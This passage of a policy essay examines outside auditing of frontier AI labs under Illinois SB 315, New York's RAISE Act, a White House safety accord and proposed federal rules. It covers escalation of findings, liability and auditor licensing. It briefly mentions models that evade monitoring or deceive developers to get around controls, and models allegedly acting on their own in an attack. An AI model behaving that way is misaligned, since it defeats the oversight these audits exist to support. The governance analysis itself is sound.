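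The law does not require the auditor to test a model. If a lab's framework promises expert red teaming for biological weapons, the auditor checks that the red teaming happened. Finding out whether the experts missed something requires a different kind of assessment.

The quality of the audit therefore depends on how much the lab promised. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law, argues that penalising labs for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that are cautious about what they promise. Illinois's law has partly the same problem. It lists ten subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds and internal use of models, but lets the lab choose the thresholds. But the framework is public, so anyone can compare a vague promise with a rival's more specific one.

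According to the same critique, "cursory tick-box consultants" would satisfy New York's law as well as rigorous evaluators. Similarly, the Illinois senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee in May that the state's bill would let even his next-door neighbour serve as an auditor, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Lawmakers then required auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of working with people who understand frontier model safety. But auditors don't need a licence, and no public body has to approve the choice of auditor.

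The lab may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law doesn't define that term. It would surely include owning shares. It's unclear whether it would include the large amount of other business that a consultancy like Accenture does with Anthropic, which is where a clear rule would help most.

The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The lab makes the redactions and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits.

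The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If labs learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the definition.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft did not. The document is two pages long and asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

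1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
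4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is useful because it makes a named group of directors responsible for ensuring that someone acts on an auditor's finding. Most rules on outside testing leave this out.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no mechanism for enforcing the safety commitments, and that "morally binding" was Trump's own phrase. Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

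The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract and then wait a long time for the report.

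OpenAI presented its November pilots as part of its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz thought that plausible. The third layer allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so Apollo Research or METR could qualify. But the pilots focus on alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use. The Accord's controls also cover biological and chemical risks, so the pilots alone would not fully satisfy the third layer.

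The table compares the Accord with the three sets of rules described above.

| Rules | What an outsider checks | What stays voluntary | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The model, for its gravest risks | Signing the code | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the lab kept its own promises and has working internal controls | Outside tests of the model; the level of the thresholds | January 2028 |
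| California SB 53 | Nothing | All outside testing, though the lab must disclose how much it used | January 2026 |
| White House Accord | Whether internal controls work | Everything | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 |

No row combines a test of the model with an audit of the company. A lab that operates in Europe and Illinois will eventually face both, but neither set of rules requires the evaluator and the auditor to share their findings. For example, an evaluator might find that a model can evade monitoring while an auditor certifies that the lab fully followed its monitoring policy.

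### Where a bad finding goes

If evaluators inside a lab discover that its monitoring system can't detect what agents do with a certain tool, they will usually tell their contact at the lab first. This may be enough for a simple flaw. Anthropic, for example, took less than a day to fix one of the flaws METR found. GovAI's first option for escalation has no formal procedure, so it would rely on the lab's goodwill.

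A lab's goodwill is less reliable when the fix would delay a launch. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. An outside evaluator with four months of access would probably find it harder to be heard than those employees, who saw their colleagues and managers every day.

GovAI's second option is to name a senior employee who is responsible for safety and must deal with the findings. GovAI recommends this for every lab, and wants the lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt, how it plans to do so, and regular progress reports. Publishing these makes it awkward for the lab to quietly drop a recommendation. But the senior employee still works for the chief executive, who may want the launch to go ahead.

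GovAI's third option is to send serious or unresolved concerns to a body that oversees the executives, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This route partly exists, since Transluce is already due to report to OpenAI's committee. That committee can halt the release of a model under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025.

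The committee can halt a release but doesn't have to. The Accord calls on such a committee to make sure the company fixes problems, but it doesn't define a problem or set a deadline. Directors learn about the company mostly from its executives, so a complete report from an outsider may be the best independent evidence they get.

The fourth option is to tell a government. GovAI recommends this for particularly serious concerns that a lab's own governance has failed to address, but only as embedded assessments mature. At present, a confidentiality clause could forbid the evaluator from doing this, and the Illinois law doesn't require an auditor who finds a grave danger to warn anyone except the lab.

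The state would hear about some dangers from the lab. In Illinois, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California generally allows 15 days. But an incident has to be more than a bad test result. Illinois counts four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
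- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and, by most accounts, did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would count only if it fit the last category. Almost every phrase in that category's definition is open to legal argument. The monitoring flaw in the example wouldn't count until a model had used it.

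When a report arrives, the Illinois agency and the attorney general "shall review" it and "may transmit" it to lawmakers or the federal government. The law doesn't require them to intervene, and it doesn't let them block a model. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The law's main duties cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be at most about 0.2% of a company's revenue for the year.

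The lab has a legal duty to act in some cases. An Illinois lab must comply with its own framework, so if it has promised to hold back any model that crosses a threshold, it would break the law by ignoring a finding that a model had done so. Ignoring the finding would probably be legal if the lab had promised only to "consider" it. Signatories of the EU code make a stronger commitment, promising not to proceed with a model unless they themselves judge its gravest risks acceptable. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

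Employees have some legal protection if they take a finding outside the normal reporting chain. Illinois forbids developers to punish staff who assess safety risks for telling the state, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a serious danger. The law doesn't list embedded evaluators among those recipients, so an engineer would have more legal protection reporting the monitoring flaw to the attorney general than to the evaluator.

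### Who answers for harm from a model that passed

The Illinois law does not give victims the right to sue a lab for violating it. It leaves their other legal rights intact, so they can still sue a lab for negligence, for example. The law does not shield a lab from such claims on the grounds that an auditor approved its procedures.

A lab that is sued would cite its outside audit in court. A clean report is some evidence that the lab took care, but if the report contains warnings the lab never answered, it is evidence that the lab didn't. It is unknown how much weight a judge or jury would give either report, because no court has yet tried a case about a frontier model that passed an outside assessment.

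In one of the first cases, plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law through the Hugging Face attack. They argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying that the models acted on their own. Duball also cites Anthropic's share sale prospectus, in which the company warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and noted that it isn't clear which laws apply. In Europe, a revised directive due to apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software won't have to prove that its developer was careless.

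The evaluator's legal liability is even less settled. METR took no fee for its assessments of GPT-5 and Codex-Max, did not certify either model as safe, and listed the assurances it had relied on. Someone harmed by either model would struggle to show that METR owed them a legal duty. A paid auditor who signs a report certifying the results, as Illinois will require, seems more likely to be held liable, but the Illinois law doesn't make that auditor liable to the public.

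Auditors could become careless if they face too little liability, but too much could drive away the few organisations that can do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They also want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that has to pay for damage caused by AI would have a strong reason to read the audit closely and to charge more if it did not seem thorough.

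### How much should be compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it already exists. METR was working inside Anthropic in March 2026, almost two years before the first Illinois audits fall due. Labs can also change a voluntary arrangement as fast as they change their models, while a legislature may take years to revise a threshold set in law. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the right mix of assessments depends partly on how a company deploys the model and what expertise it already has. Labs may also be franker with evaluators when an admission doesn't go straight to a prosecutor. But voluntary testing doesn't cover labs that decline it, and those may well be the labs that most need outside scrutiny.

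Supporters of licensed private auditors want to keep the expertise and speed of organisations like METR while making it harder for a lab to hire a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors by tier and speciality, so that a firm qualified to check computer security couldn't pass judgement on biology. An auditor who could lose accreditation for a careless report would have a financial reason to be honest, which might offset the wish to please the client. Licensing auditors has worked tolerably well for company accounts, despite some spectacular failures. In AI, the weak point is the supply of qualified auditors. A strict licensing body might at first find only a handful of organisations to license, and a lax one would license people like Curran's neighbour.

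The case for state testing with a power to block releases is that a lab racing its rivals has reason to release a model even after a private auditor publishes a warning. If a government can stop every lab on the same grounds, no lab falls behind its rivals by waiting. A state can also use secret intelligence, and the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June showed that it can act within days. The present American review includes no power to block a release, and Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know its details. A power to block under secret criteria would be worse than the present scheme in one respect, because neither the lab nor the public could tell a safety decision from a political one.

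Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combine several of these ideas. Labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time, which they now rarely have, to report a bad finding while it could still change what the lab does next. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit.

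Safety advocates had accused Anthropic of asking for too little. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), critics found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary test result probably couldn't meet that standard, because a finding that a model helps novices make a weapon, for example, shows a serious danger but not that anyone is about to use the weapon.

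The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the wording had stayed and covered SB 315, a federal system with unlicensed evaluators could have replaced Illinois's audits. SB 315 handles overlap with federal rules more carefully, letting a developer follow them instead only if they require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

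The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in 2026. In it, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that any badly built assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

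The Illinois law on frontier models defines a catastrophe by the damage from a single event, so separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to would fall outside the definition, however many people died. An auditor could truthfully certify that the chatbot's developer had complied with the law. The developer could then show the certificate to customers, legislators and juries, most of whom would not know how little it covered.

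A wider audit would reduce that danger. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm among the risks an auditor should examine, alongside misuse, faulty behaviour and theft. Such an audit would require people with quite different skills from those of METR or Apollo Research, and the field is already short of people. A simpler safeguard would be to require every audit report to begin by listing the harms the auditors didn't examine.
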